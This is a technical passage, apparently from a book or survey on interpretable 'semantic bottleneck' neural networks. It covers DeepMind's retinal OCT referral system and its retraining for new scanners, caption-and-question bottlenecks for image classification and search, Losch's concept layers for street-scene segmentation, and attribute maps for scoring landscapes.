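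The viewer also shows the thickness and volume of each tissue, and a doctor can reject a recommendation if the map is obviously wrong, for instance because the scan was blurred. The step from map to referral is harder to follow, because the second network is a deep network whose layers have no assigned meanings. DeepDriving's controller was a formula that a person could work through by hand. A doctor could in principle relabel a region and rerun the second network, but De Fauw's experiments don't include such edits. Koh and colleagues later tested similar edits on knee x-rays.

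### Comparison with eight experts

The test used 997 patients who were not in the training set. The researchers determined the right decision for each from the patient's later records, which showed what the disease turned out to be. Four retina specialists and four optometrists with extra training judged the same patients twice, once from the scan alone and once from the scan, a photograph of the retina and clinical notes. The system received only the scan.

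With the scan alone, the system chose the wrong referral for 5.5% of patients. The two best specialists were wrong for 6.7% and 6.8%, not significantly worse than the system. The other six did significantly worse, with error rates from 10% to 24.1%, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*. When given the extra information, five experts came close to the system and three remained significantly worse. The system never recommended only observation for a patient who needed urgent referral. The task is hard even for specialists, since all eight agreed on only 63.5% of cases when they had all the information.

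De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the referral directly from the scan. It had the same 5.5% error rate, so the tissue map made no measurable difference to accuracy on these patients. The direct network needed no hand-labelled slices. It might have done better if tuned separately, because it used the settings chosen for the two-stage system.

### Retraining half of the system

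The tissue map helped explain why the system failed on scans from a different machine. All the training scans came from one Topcon model. When De Fauw and colleagues tested the system on 116 patients scanned with a Heidelberg Engineering machine, whose images have higher contrast, it made the wrong referral for 46.6% of them. The maps showed that the first network had mistaken structures that looked sharper in the new scans for additional layers of the retina, and that its five copies disagreed widely.

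Ophthalmologists then labelled 527 slices from 152 scans taken on the new machine. The researchers added a short input branch for each type of scanner to the first network, retrained it on these slices and the original 877 scans, and left the second network unchanged. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. They also ran a smaller test on a third scanner, made by Zeiss.

| Scanner | Test set | Error before retraining (%) | Newly labelled scans | Error after retraining (%) |
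|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topcon (original) | 997 patients | 5.5 | none | not applicable |
| Heidelberg | 116 patients | 46.6 | 152 | 3.4 |
| Zeiss | 61 scans | 16.4 | 6 | 9.8 |

The system computes f(g(x)), where g turns the scan x into a tissue map and f turns the map into a referral. A new scanner produces a different scan x′ of the same tissue. If a retrained network g′ turns x′ into the same map that g would produce from x, then f(g′(x′)) = f(g(x)), and what f learned from almost 15,000 scans about how diseases appear still applies.

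This works because the map's categories have names, so an ophthalmologist can look at a new scan and draw the correct map for training g′. Nobody can do the same for the middle layer of an end-to-end network, because its values are unnamed. Engineers would have to collect final diagnoses for scans from the new scanner, which may take months of follow-up, or scan the same eyes on both machines and train the new network to match the old values. Yi's group used the same property when it replaced a faulty shape recogniser and kept the rest of its system.

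De Fauw and colleagues tested the end-to-end network only on the original scanner, so it is unclear how many diagnosed cases the map saved. The end-to-end network might have needed far fewer than 14,884 to adapt to a new scanner, since it wouldn't have had to start from scratch. The team also used 112 further scans from the Heidelberg machine to choose settings. With only 116 test patients, the true error rate could plausibly lie between about 1% and 9%. On the Zeiss scanner, six labelled scans removed only four of ten errors.

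### What the map leaves out

Each voxel gets exactly one label, so the map can't record how bright or grainy a tissue is. Two areas labelled "retina" are identical to the second network, even if one reflects much more light. The label also covers all the layers of the retina. De Fauw and colleagues warn that the design may not transfer directly to diagnoses that depend on finer information. They suggest giving each voxel several labels or adding channels for continuous quantities such as inflammation, and say this could help with the nerve fibre layer, which matters in glaucoma.

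The group's next system no longer relied on the tissue map alone. Yim, Chopra and colleagues (2020), in *Using AI to predict retinal disease progression*, tried to predict whether patients with "wet" macular degeneration in one eye would develop it in the other within six months. One network received the tissue map and another received the raw scan, and the system combined their predictions. According to VentureBeat, the researchers added the raw scan because earlier work had linked the disease to features that the map didn't capture, including tissue reflectivity and a type of deposit called reticular pseudodrusen.

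The prediction also draws on the raw scan, so correcting the map would alter only part of it. A doctor can still use the map to watch the tissue change from visit to visit. Predicting the disease is much harder than deciding whether to refer a patient. With the threshold set so that 90% of scans not followed by the disease raised no alarm, the system identified about a third of the scans that were followed by it.

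### A trial in optometry practices

De Fauw's test used past cases and excluded scans too poor to interpret and conditions with fewer than ten cases. Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2025) later reported a prospective trial, which recruits patients as they arrive, in *Tele-ophthalmology-enabled and artificial intelligence-ready referral pathway for community optometry referrals*. They ran the system on scans of people whom optometrists in UK practices suspected of having retinal disease.

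The system could process scans from only 204 of 396 participants. It supported scanners from two of the makers found in the practices, and 30% of the images from those two had an unsuitable size or format. DeepMind had said in *A major milestone for the treatment of eye disease* (2018) that the technology could easily be applied to different types of scanner. Having to retrain only one network makes that easier, but someone still has to label slices for each machine and make its files readable.

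On the scans it could process, the system referred 96.4% of the people who needed a referral. It also referred four out of five people who didn't need one, but there were few such people, so this estimate is imprecise. It identified 74% of urgent cases and correctly classified 90% of the others as not urgent (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Teleophthalmology versus standard of care for community optometry referrals of retinal disease*). Hospital specialists who reviewed cases remotely did better than the system, and community optometrists did about as well.

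Part of the gap came from the referral rules. The human assessors took clinical history and patients' wishes into account, while the system used only the scan and fixed rules. When Sharma and colleagues judged the system by its own rules, every patient it referred did need a referral, but it detected only 82.6% of the diagnoses.

A clinic with different referral rules could keep the first network and retrain the second on its own decisions, the reverse of what De Fauw's group did. Retraining wouldn't supply information that isn't in the scan, such as a patient's history.

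### Later systems

In early 2025, more than six years after publication, the system was "still not in routine use", according to Pearse Keane, the Moorfields ophthalmologist who started the project (Jones, 2025, *The human driving AI in ophthalmology*). He says that engineers have to rewrite experimental code as a medical device, and that a company claiming its software runs on any OCT machine must give regulators evidence for every machine. A semantic intermediate layer can reduce the retraining needed for a new scanner, but the system must still be tested on each one.

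Keane's group later built RETFound, a general model that learned from 1.6 million retinal images and has no tissue map. Other groups fine-tune it for particular tasks. *Fine Tuning RETFound with Clinically Guided Foveal ROI for Automated DRIL Classification* (Chakrapani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) does so to detect damage to the retina's inner layers in diabetic patients. The Ophthalmologist's *Optimizing nAMD Treatment with AI* (2026) reports that a team in Bangladesh uses RETFound on an OCT device to check the eyes of people on a remote island. RETFound's features have no names, so an ophthalmologist couldn't adapt it to a new scanner by labelling tissue and leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

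Some later evidence also suggests that named features add little accuracy. Ophthalmology 360 reports that adding expert-marked features did not improve a 2023 model that predicts a form of retinal degeneration from OCT scans. *SAIL* (2026) uses tissue labels only in pretraining. Its disease classifier first learns to outline the layers of the retina, so that the heat maps later used to explain its decisions fit the anatomy better. The labels affect the features, as in the face and pedestrian networks, but the diagnosis doesn't have to be computed from the labels.

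Systems for a single disease have produced stronger results in clinics. An OCT system for diabetic macular swelling had a sensitivity of 98.8% and a specificity of 90.7% in 603 patients, according to Insight's *AI OCT system cuts unnecessary diabetic eye referrals in clinical trial*. HealthDay's *AI-OCT-Based System Noninferior for Diabetic Macular Edema Detection* (2026) reports that using the system as a second check reduced unnecessary referrals in a later randomised trial of 276 patients. This system has an easier task than De Fauw's, which had to sort more than 50 conditions into four levels of urgency.

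Tissue measurements are still used where a doctor makes the final decision. Keane says that some systems measure the fluid in OCT scans to guide eye injections, so the doctor does the job of De Fauw's second network. Jeffry Hogg, also of Moorfields, told The Ophthalmologist that the doctor is responsible for a decision based on the software's measurements, but that more of the liability could fall on the manufacturer if the software also recommended the treatment.

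## Replacing the image with a caption and ten questions and answers

De Fauw's tissue map needed only 15 labels because it covers one organ. No list that short covers ordinary photographs, so *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks* (Bucher, Herbin and Jurie, 2018) uses English sentences instead. Its system describes a photograph with a caption and ten questions and answers, then works only from that text. The paper calls this stage a "semantic bottleneck", a phrase also used in the name of a 2019 network design for street scenes.

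### From 10,000 fixed questions to ten chosen ones

Bucher's doctoral thesis, *Apprentissage et exploitation de représentations sémantiques pour la classification* (Bucher, 2018), describes an earlier version with a fixed list, the 10,000 most frequent question-answer pairs from the VQA dataset. An answering network gave each pair a probability for the photograph. For example, "What animal is in the image? Dog" should get a high value if the photograph shows a dog. These probabilities form a named layer like Wu's 256 words, with a question and answer in place of each word.

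A classifier given only these probabilities reached an mAP of 52.8 at naming the objects in COCO photographs, compared with 61.1 for a classifier given image features. But 10,000 probabilities are too many for a person to check, and most of the questions are irrelevant to any given photograph. The next version therefore generates ten questions for each photograph.

### The four parts

A VGG-19 network pretrained on ImageNet first turns the photograph into a list of numbers, which a learned layer reduces to 512. Four other components, all built on LSTMs, carry out the remaining steps.

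1. The caption generator writes one sentence about the picture, much as Vinyals's system does.
2. The question generator starts from the image numbers multiplied, entry by entry, by a 512-number code for the caption. It writes a question, updates its state with the question and its answer, and writes the next one.
3. The answering model multiplies the image numbers by a code for the question and by the average code of the earlier questions and answers. It turns the product into a short answer. The average lets it handle a question such as "What are they doing?", which depends on what came before.
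4. The encoder turns the text into a final list of 512 numbers for the task at hand.

If c is the code for the caption, and qₖ and aₖ are the codes for question and answer number k, the encoder computes

z₀ = c, zₖ = LSTM(zₖ₋₁, qₖ, aₖ),

and z₁₀ goes to the final classification or search step. The image numbers enter the first three components but not this formula, so the text is a full bottleneck.

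The questions, like the answers, contain information about the photograph, because the question generator has access to it. "Is the giraffe eating?" gives the encoder evidence of a giraffe, whatever the answer. Someone correcting the text may therefore have to change a question as well as an answer.

### Training, and how the questions change with the task

Training has two phases. In the first, the caption generator learns from human captions, and the answering model learns from Visual Dialog, a dataset that adds ten human-written questions and answers to each COCO photograph. In the second, the question generator and the encoder train together. The question generator first learns to imitate the human questions. Once it stops improving, Bucher and colleagues drop the imitation goal and continue training only on the error in the final task, so the questions shift towards those that help the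 encoder. They also fine-tune the caption generator and the answering model on the task.

For classification, the task error measures whether the system names the right objects among COCO's 80 categories. For image search, it is

max(0, m − φ(q)·φ(d⁺) + φ(q)·φ(d⁻)),

where φ is the encoder's output for a picture, q the query picture, d⁺ a picture with similar content, d⁻ one with different content and m a margin. With m = 1, a similarity of 0.8 to the right picture and 0.3 to the wrong one gives an error of 0.5. Training stops pushing the two apart once the gap reaches the margin.

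The table shows the percentage of question-and-answer sequences that contain certain words after training on each task.

| Words | Classification | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Name of any of the 80 object categories | 88 | 78 |
| "Eating" | 39 | 28 |
| "Wearing" | 29 | 21 |
| "Color" | 42 | 85 |
| "How many" | 39 | 81 |
| Day or night | 53 | 79 |

A question about eating can reveal food in the image, which helps with naming objects. Questions about colours, counts and time of day help more with finding similar scenes. The system also wastes some of its ten questions on repeats.

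### Accuracy

For image search, Bucher and colleagues followed the evaluation of Larlus and Gordo (2017), who defined the task of finding pictures with the same meaning and found that people judge this similarity consistently. Two pictures count as similar if their human-written captions share words, with rare words counting more. The search score is higher when a system ranks the most similar pictures first, and the figures below summarise it over result lists of 1 to 128 pictures.

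| What the final step receives | Classification, mAP | Image search |
|---|---|---|
| Generated caption | 51.6 | 73.6 |
| Ten questions and answers | 49.9 | 71.9 |
| Caption, questions and answers (the bottleneck) | 56.0 | 79.9 |
| Image features | 61.1 | 72.7 |
| Image features and generated caption | not reported | 75.1 |
| Image features and the whole generated text | 64.2 | not reported |
| Human-written caption, questions and answers | 72.2 | not reported |

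Replacing the image with text lowered classification performance by about five points. The comparison favors the text, because the image baseline used frozen VGG-19 features and learned only its last layer from COCO, while the text came from a caption generator and an answering model trained on large amounts of human text about COCO pictures. The experiments don't include a network with all its layers trained on the 80 categories, which would have been a stronger baseline.

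Adding the text to the image features raised the score by 3.1 points, although the text came from the same frozen network. As with Wu's word layer, the gain presumably came from what the text generators had learned about which details people mention. Human-written text did much better than generated text, so better generators would help. Even human-written text scored well below 100, though, probably because people leave out many details when they describe an image.

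In image search, the generated text beat image features combined with a caption by 4.8 points and image features alone by 7.2. However, the measure defines similarity through human captions, which favours a system that works in captions. The encoder also mattered, since comparing the words of the generated text without one scored only 75.1.

### How many errors people caught

Bucher and colleagues then tested whether the text helps people notice mistakes. They showed users 1,000 test photographs with the generated text and asked, for each of the 80 categories, whether the text left out an object, mentioned one that wasn't there or was correct. They compared these judgements with the errors the classifier had made.

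| | Missed objects | Invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the classifier made | 614 | 588 |
| Errors the users flagged | 379 | 485 |
| Flags that matched a real error | 308 | 213 |

Users caught 521 of the 1,202 errors, or 43%, and 60% of their flags were right. For missed objects, 81% of the flags were right, compared with 44% for falsely detected ones. When the researchers discarded the labels that users distrusted, about 4% of the total, the mAP on the remaining labels rose from 54.3 to 84.2. Discarding the classifier's least confident labels instead, about 7% of the total, raised it only to 66.1.

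These figures show that errors in the text and errors in the labels often occur together. They are weaker evidence that the text would help someone in practice, because the users could see the photograph and so could name the objects without the system. More than half the errors also went unflagged. In one example, the caption and answers were consistent with the picture but not detailed enough for the classifier to predict "giraffe".

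### Turning zebras into cows

Because the encoder receives only text, a user can change a search by editing a sentence. In one example, Bucher and colleagues edited two answers about a photograph of zebras, replacing "zebras" with "cows" and increasing the number of animals by one. The system then returned different pictures, but the researchers didn't measure how often such edits work. Two years later, this kind of intervention became a selling point of concept bottleneck models.

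Anyone who can write can edit the text, and edits aren't limited to a fixed vocabulary. But editing text is messier than changing one number in DeepDriving's table of distances, because the same fact can appear in the caption, a question and several answers. If a user changes only one of them, the encoder receives a contradictory description, and the design doesn't determine which version prevails.

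### Does text guarantee a readable reason?

A user can read all the text given to the encoder but cannot see how the encoder uses it. The LSTM compresses the caption and ten question-answer pairs into 512 numbers with no assigned meanings, and a second learned step turns those into a label or a ranking. The text therefore limits the possible reasons for a decision but does not identify the actual one. De Fauw's referral network had the same limitation. A user can partly address it by deleting one answer at a time and rerunning the encoder to see which answers affect the result.

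A deeper difficulty is that the network may not use words with their ordinary meanings. Saifullah, Wen and colleagues (2023) trained a caption model's prompt and a simple classifier together in *Seeing in Words*, using only ImageNet labels. The classifier received only the generated words. Accuracy rose to 67.1%, from 42.8% with ordinary captions, but the text became lists of repeated words. A picture of a rifle produced relevant words, "rifle gun rifle rifle rifle", but the output for a picture labelled "lab coat", showing three people in a laboratory, included "fish", "oyster" and "aquarium". Forbidding repeated words made the output more varied but cut accuracy to 62.1%.

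Bucher's question generator was under similar pressure once it was no longer trained to imitate human questions. Its questions stayed recognisable, and the words in the table above suit each task, but the experiments didn't test whether the answers had the same meaning for the encoder as for people.

Even an ordinary caption generator can produce text that another network uses differently than people do. In *Communication breakdown*, Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022) gave people and a network a caption and ten nearly identical video frames and asked which frame the caption described. They chose the test cases so that the network would be right on half of those with machine-written captions. On the same captions, people were right 12.8% of the time, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. With human-written captions, people scored 54.3% and the network 16.3%.

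The machine captions therefore carried information that helped the network but was nearly useless to people. This is a form of leakage, which is information about the answer beyond the meaning of the named values or, in this case, the words. The caption generator and the network both used CLIP's image encoder, which may explain part of the effect.

### How much of a picture fits into text

Caption generators have improved greatly since 2018, but replacing a picture with text still loses information. In *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models wrote captions for 657 pictures, and a text-only model answered 33,027 multiple-choice questions from the captions alone. GPT-5 got close to 98% right when it saw the pictures, and the text-only model scored about 9 points lower using GPT-5's captions. The drop was up to 16.4 points for other strong commercial models and up to 32.4 for open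 models.

Lengthening captions from about 21 words to about 317 raised scores by 33.8 points on average, but lengthening them further to 471 words added almost nothing. Bucher's text, a one-sentence caption with ten short questions and answers, is nearer the short end of this range. Replacing the image with text lowered scores most for scenes that a robot would have to act in and least for pages from online shops.

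*Read Before You Use* (2026) found a similar loss when it replaced the images in an AI system's memory with generated captions. Of 245 items that had contained enough information to answer a question, 61% to 67% still did, depending on the caption model. In one case, the captions didn't mention that some dates on a whiteboard had been crossed out. Text can be enough for other tasks. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model correctly answered over 75% of reasoning questions using captions written by stronger models.

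### Caption bottleneck models in 2026

In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (July 2026), Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues at Middle East Technical University in Ankara returned to classifying pictures purely from text. A frozen off-the-shelf multimodal model, Qwen3-VL, writes five captions per picture (three for ImageNet), prompted to describe visible details such as colour, shape and texture. A program then replaces any class name or group name with a phrase like "the object". A text network, RoBERTa, learns to predict the class from the censored captions and averages its scores over them.

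The caption model never receives feedback from the task, so training can't turn its sentences into a private code the way it did in *Seeing in Words*. Bucher's system did tune its text generators to the task, and it let the text name the objects being classified.

The 2026 system also partly identifies which words mattered by deleting a phrase and measuring how far the score of the correct class falls. In an invented example, the score for "cardinal" is 4.1 with the phrase "pointed red crest" and 2.6 without it, so the phrase has an importance of 1.5. Grouping similar phrases from many pictures gives a list of concepts for each class, so nobody has to write one beforehand.

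The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with two concept models that score image features against lists of concepts.

| Dataset | Captions only | PS-CBM (2026) | HybridCBM (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.42 | 89.80 | 97.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 81.14 | 72.10 | 86.22 |
| Birds (CUB) | 76.92 | 70.10 | 84.25 |
| Food-101 | 93.68 | 83.00 | 92.62 |
| Flowers-102 | 84.23 | 97.90 | 99.23 |
| ImageNet | 73.90 | 74.00 | 83.67 |

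The three systems use different underlying networks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the text, but it does show that captions can support good recognition. Captions fell furthest behind the other two systems on flowers, where similar species may differ in ways that are hard to describe.

Cagliyan and colleagues also tested edits on the 20 classes the system most often got wrong in each of three datasets. They added the top-ranked phrase of the correct class to each caption, and accuracy rose by 12 to 14 points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds. This confirms that the system's predictions depend on the text. But they chose each phrase by looking up the correct class, whether or not the photograph showed the feature, which comes close to giving the classifier the correct label. Accuracy might rise by more or less if a person corrected genuine mistakes in the captions.

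They call the design "leakage-free" by construction. That holds for image features, which never reach the classifier, and the censoring removes the most obvious shortcut. But the design can't rule out the hidden cues that Dessì and colleagues found in captions from an ordinary, frozen generator. A multimodal model that recognises a cardinal might infer the crest that cardinals usually have and describe it as if it were visible, even if the bird in the photograph has flattened it.

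The 2026 paper presents its approach as "a new paradigm", and none of its 33 references is to Bucher's 2018 work, which Koh's group had listed among the forerunners of concept bottleneck models. Bucher's system already classified photographs from generated text alone. The closest relative the paper discusses is a 2025 model that generates explanations but also passes image features to its classifier. The 2026 system differs from Bucher's in its frozen caption model, its censoring and its phrase lists.

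## Semantic bottleneck layers for street scenes and landscapes

A caption gives little information about exactly where things are. Street-scene systems need that information because they do semantic segmentation, labelling every pixel as road, car, person and so on. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) kept the locations by giving each concept a map instead of a single score. They inserted this layer of named concepts into an already trained network.

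### Inserting a layer into a finished network

The network was PSPNet, which passes a picture through several blocks of layers, then through a "pyramid" layer that combines fine detail with averages over larger areas, and finally through layers that choose a class for each pixel. It had learned 19 classes from Cityscapes, the street photographs that Müller's group also used. Losch and colleagues added the named layer in three steps:

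1. They chose the concepts from Broden+, a collection of photographs in which annotators had marked 351 kinds of object part and 26 materials pixel by pixel. They picked 59 parts and 11 materials that matter in a street, such as a car's wheel, a building's window, a person's torso, brick and skin. They left out whole objects such as "car", because detecting those would only move the segmentation task to an earlier layer.
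2. They fitted one linear detector per concept without changing the network. If x is the list of feature values at one place in the picture, the detector's score there is w·x + b. Parts and materials had separate training errors, since a pixel can show both a door and wood.
3. They replaced the original feature maps with the 70 concept maps and retrained all the later layers on Cityscapes. The detectors and everything before them stayed fixed.

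The later layers receive only the 70 maps, so the semantic layer is a full bottleneck. Training on segmentation can't change the detectors, just as training on referrals couldn't change De Fauw's tissue network.

However, De Fauw's tissue labels came from eye scans, while Losch's concept labels came from photographs that mostly don't show streets. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in recent models in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*. A wheel detector that is accurate on one collection of photographs may fail on another where wheels look different. They suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it does so, the larger the expected concept errors. Losch's 2019 experiments measured how well the whole network segmented streets, but not how accurately the detectors found wheels and windows there.

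### Position and number of concepts

The table shows the results on the 500 Cityscapes validation pictures. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the right class.

| Network | Maps replaced by 70 concepts | mIoU | Pixel accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original PSPNet | none | 78.5 | 95.2 |
| PSPNet with extra training | none | 76.2 | 95.6 |
| Layer at block 1 | 128 | 74.4 | 95.5 |
| Layer at block 2 | 256 | 74.7 | 95.5 |
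| Layer at block 3 | 512 | 73.1 | 95.1 |
| Layer at block 4 | 1,024 | 76.2 | 95.5 |
| Layer after the pyramid | 4,096 | 72.8 | 94.7 |
| Layer just before the output | 512 | 65.1 | 94.3 |

The second row is the fair baseline because it shows the original network retrained for as long as the modified ones. This retraining lowered its mIoU by 2.3 points but raised its pixel accuracy, because the training error is based on per-pixel correctness, whereas mIoU gives a rare class such as bicycles as much weight as road.

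Compared with that baseline, the layer at block 4 did not lower the score, the one after the pyramid lowered it by 3.4 points and the one just before the output lowered it by 11.1. This is probably largely because the many layers after block 4 can combine the concept maps in complicated ways, whereas little such processing can follow a layer near the output.

Two years later, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021) trained the baselines themselves in *Semantic Bottlenecks* and found a similar pattern. PSPNet scored 77.6 without the layer, 77.4 with it at the equivalent of block 4 and 74.7 with it after the pyramid. With a newer network, MS-OCRNet, the layer lowered the score by 1.4 to 2.3 points, depending on its position.

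The 2019 network's mIoU also fell as the number of concepts was reduced. With the layer after the pyramid, it was 76.4 with all 377 concepts, 76.0 with 162, 72.8 with 70, 65.1 with 36 and 26.0 with 6. With six concepts, pixel accuracy was still 82.1%, presumably because a few large classes cover most of a street picture.

### Irrelevant concepts

A layer with all 377 concepts matched the retrained baseline, although many of the concepts, such as parts of furniture and household appliances, have nothing to do with streets. Losch and colleagues therefore tested whether the choice of concepts mattered. They built layers of five sizes, from 6 to 86 concepts, using either concepts they considered relevant or a random selection of the others. Relevant concepts gave better pixel accuracy in the smaller layers, particularly below about 60 concepts, but the difference was negligible at 86.

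A detector trained on sofa cushions still computes a number at every point of a street photograph. The number is a weighted sum of the network's features, so it varies with what is at that point. Suppose the network relies on two features, a and b, and two detectors with irrelevant names happen to compute s₁ = a + b and s₂ = a − b. The next layer can recover a as (s₁ + s₂)/2 and b as (s₁ − s₂)/2, so no information is lost, whatever the detectors are called.

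Later work worked out this argument for detectors with random, untrained weights. *VLG-CBM* (2024) proves that a linear classifier on top of such detectors can approximate any linear classifier on the original features. The average error falls linearly as detectors are added and reaches zero when there are as many detectors as features. By this result alone, 86 detectors on 4,096 features would leave about 98% of the error. But Schmalwasser and colleagues point out that a network's features tend to vary in far fewer independent directions than there are features. If they vary in only m directions, m random detectors are enough to reconstruct them exactly. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found the same effect in classifying digits as odd or even, where adding meaningless concepts brought accuracy close to that of the full features.

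The good segmentation scores of the larger layers therefore show that the layers have enough capacity, not that their maps match their concept names. Below about 60 concepts, the choice of concepts did affect the scores, so relevant detectors carried more of the information the task needs. This still doesn't prove that the "wheel" detector finds wheels, because a detector that responds to the lower half of any vehicle would also help.

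Losch's layer passes on raw scores. In the 2021 study, converting them into probabilities lowered the mIoU after the pyramid from 74.7 to 43.0. The later layers evidently rely on fine gradations in the scores, which leave room for leakage. Some of the drop may simply occur because the conversion squeezes most values close to zero, which could make them harder to use.

### Removing the building concepts

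Losch and colleagues also tested whether the later layers use the concepts sensibly. They set every positive score for building parts, such as windows, doors and roofs, to zero and ran the rest of the network again. If the network recognises buildings by those parts, it should stop finding buildings and still find everything else. The table shows the IoU of the affected class for this and three similar interventions.

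| Concepts removed | Class measured | Nothing removed | Removed at block 4 | Removed after the pyramid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building parts | Building | 91.4 | 0.0 | 25.5 |
| Car parts | Car | 93.9 | 0.0 | 25.7 |
| Motorbike parts | Motorbike | 63.2 | 8.9 | 22.4 |
| Bicycle parts | Bicycle | 74.1 | 7.7 | 39.1 |

Most other classes changed little. In one example image, the network with the layer at block 4 relabelled the buildings as wall, and the one with the layer after the pyramid relabelled them as sky.

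The network still partly recognises buildings after the pyramid, so it must also recognise them from other maps. Likely candidates are maps of materials such as brick and glass, and of the parts of things usually found next to buildings, because the pyramid mixes in information from wide areas.

Removing the parts of one class also reduced accuracy for some similar classes. Removing the car parts at block 4 cut the IoU for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6, although trucks have their own "wheel" and "windshield" maps. Removing the bicycle parts cut the IoU for motorbikes from 63.2 to 11.6. Losch and colleagues attribute such effects to shared parts, such as wheels and handlebars. Editing "car wheel" would therefore probably affect trucks as well.

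Deleting maps by name has roughly the effect one would expect from the names, which is better evidence than segmentation accuracy that the names reflect how the network uses the maps. The test shows that the later layers need these maps to find buildings. It can't show that each map is accurate, because a "window" map that covered whole buildings would produce the same result.

### Tracing errors to concepts

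Losch and colleagues next used the layer after the pyramid to study the network's mistakes. For each wrongly labelled point, they averaged the 70 scores over the surrounding 3 × 3 grid, expressed them relative to their usual values, and grouped similar cases. They describe three patterns.

- Sometimes the detectors misread the image. The network labelled construction beacons, whose correct class was "sign", as people. Its confidence, the gap between its two highest class probabilities, was over 90%. The "skin" score was more than four standard deviations above normal, probably because of the beacons' colour.
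- Sometimes concepts conflict. The network labelled a person standing between cars as "car". The person's parts did score, but the car parts around them scored higher.
- Sometimes the evidence is missing. The network labelled a person in a doorway as "building", and the scores for legs, feet and torso were low even though the legs were clearly visible.

The patterns suggest different repairs. For a beacon, the repair would be better detectors or a longer list of concepts, since none of the 70 concepts is part of a sign. For a person between cars, the later layers would need to use the scores better, while for a person in a doorway, the earlier layers seem to have lost information. Losch and colleagues didn't test these repairs. They proposed adding a missing concept by hand to see whether the label becomes correct, but their experiments only removed concepts.

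Grouping the errors revealed few faults that recur across scenes. Errors on people formed 1,105 groups, and the average group came from 1.3 pictures, so most groups cover a single scene. The beacon group is slightly broader, with 41 points from three pictures.

The concept scores can also help estimate how reliable a label is. For each class, Losch and colleagues trained a small network on the 70 maps to judge whether that class was present, then ranked all pixels by the result. Labels for the top-ranked 76.3% of pixels were 99% accurate. The ranking was slightly worse than one based on the segmentation network's own class probabilities, which are available without concept scores. It worked better for classes with matching concepts than for those without, so it could help engineers find where to add concepts.

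### A score for inspectability

The 2019 experiments did not establish how well each map matches its name, and the follow-up work introduced a score for this. The conference version, *Semantic Bottlenecks* (2020), reported up to a fourfold improvement over ordinary layers, and the extended 2021 version reported up to a sixfold improvement.

The score builds on the matching test that Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. Losch and colleagues objected that its IoU threshold of 0.04 could give a layer full marks for very poor matches, and that plain IoU favours concepts that cover large areas. They therefore measured the overlap of the regions where the concept is present and of the regions where it is absent, and averaged the two:

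m = ½ (IoU of presence + IoU of absence).

If hair covers 4 of 100 pixels and a map marks 4 pixels, 2 of them hair, the IoU of presence is 2/6 = 0.33. Of the 100 pixels, 94 lie outside both regions and 98 lie outside at least one, so the IoU of absence is 94/98 = 0.96 and their mean, m, is 0.65. For each map, the method tries every combination of concept and activation threshold and keeps the one with the highest m.

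The final score is the area under the inspectability curve (AUiC). The curve shows the share of maps whose m exceeds a cutoff as the cutoff rises from 0.5 to 1, and the area under it is doubled so that the maximum score is 1. This equals the average of 2m − 1 over all maps, with negative values counted as zero. For example, four maps with m of 0.9, 0.7, 0.55 and 0.45 give values of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, which average to an AUiC of 0.325.

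An m near 0.5 means almost nothing, since a map that is always inactive scores about 0.5 for a small concept. The detector trained on hair scored 0.55 for hair, which corresponds to an IoU of only about 0.1. Its best match was "person", at 0.57. For the broad set of Broden concepts, the supervised layers raised the AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2, a clear improvement that still left most maps only loosely tied to any concept.

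### Letting the network choose its own concepts

Choosing and labelling concepts is laborious, so the follow-up also tried a layer without concept labels. At each place in the picture, this unsupervised layer turns its raw scores xₖ into

exp(xₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T),

and training gradually lowers the temperature T from 1 to 0.01. With scores of 2 and 1, the values are 0.73 and 0.27 at T = 1, but practically 1 and 0 at T = 0.1. In the end, one map is on and the others are off, and the fine gradations that could carry extra information are gone. A variant with several such groups side by side allows one active map per group.

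PSPNet reached an mIoU of 77.5 with a single group of 50 maps placed after its pyramid, compared with 77.6 for the original. The network used 40 of these maps. Simply penalising spread-out values during training did not stop networks from spreading information over several maps. In one network trained this way, keeping only the strongest map at each place cut the mIoU from 74.0 to 36.7.

People have to name the unsupervised maps afterwards. In the late layers, the maps mostly match the 19 classes the network is about to output, such as road, building, person and rider, and their AUiC for these classes rose from 0.1 to 0.6. This makes the maps easy to read but less useful as an explanation, because an engineer who sees an early version of the answer "person" can't tell whether the network relied on a torso or on skin-coloured plastic. The supervised layers could show this, but they require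 pixel labels for every part.

The semantic bottleneck studies in Losch's dissertation, *Improving trustworthiness of deep learning via inspectable and robust representations* (2024), all rely on pixel labels to train or evaluate the maps. The dissertation also finds that networks that classify whole images do not need spatial detail in the last third of their layers. Those layers could therefore use concepts labelled once per image, which are much cheaper to label.

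### Scoring landscapes by adding up attribute maps

A user can read Losch's maps but not the deep layers that turn them into a segmentation. Marcos, Lobry and Tuia (2019), in *Semantically Interpretable Activation Maps*, made the last step simple enough to follow with a calculator. They predicted how beautiful people find a landscape, using data from ScenicOrNot, a project in which the public rates outdoor photographs of Great Britain from 1 to 10. This task suits a layer of named concepts because a score of 4 without an explanation is hard to dispute or defend.

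A ResNet-50 produces 33 maps for attributes such as "still water", "rugged" and "wire". The model multiplies each map Aᵢ by a learned template Tᵢ, which gives the attribute's weight at each position, and adds everything up:

score = b + Σᵢ wᵢ (Tᵢ · Aᵢ).

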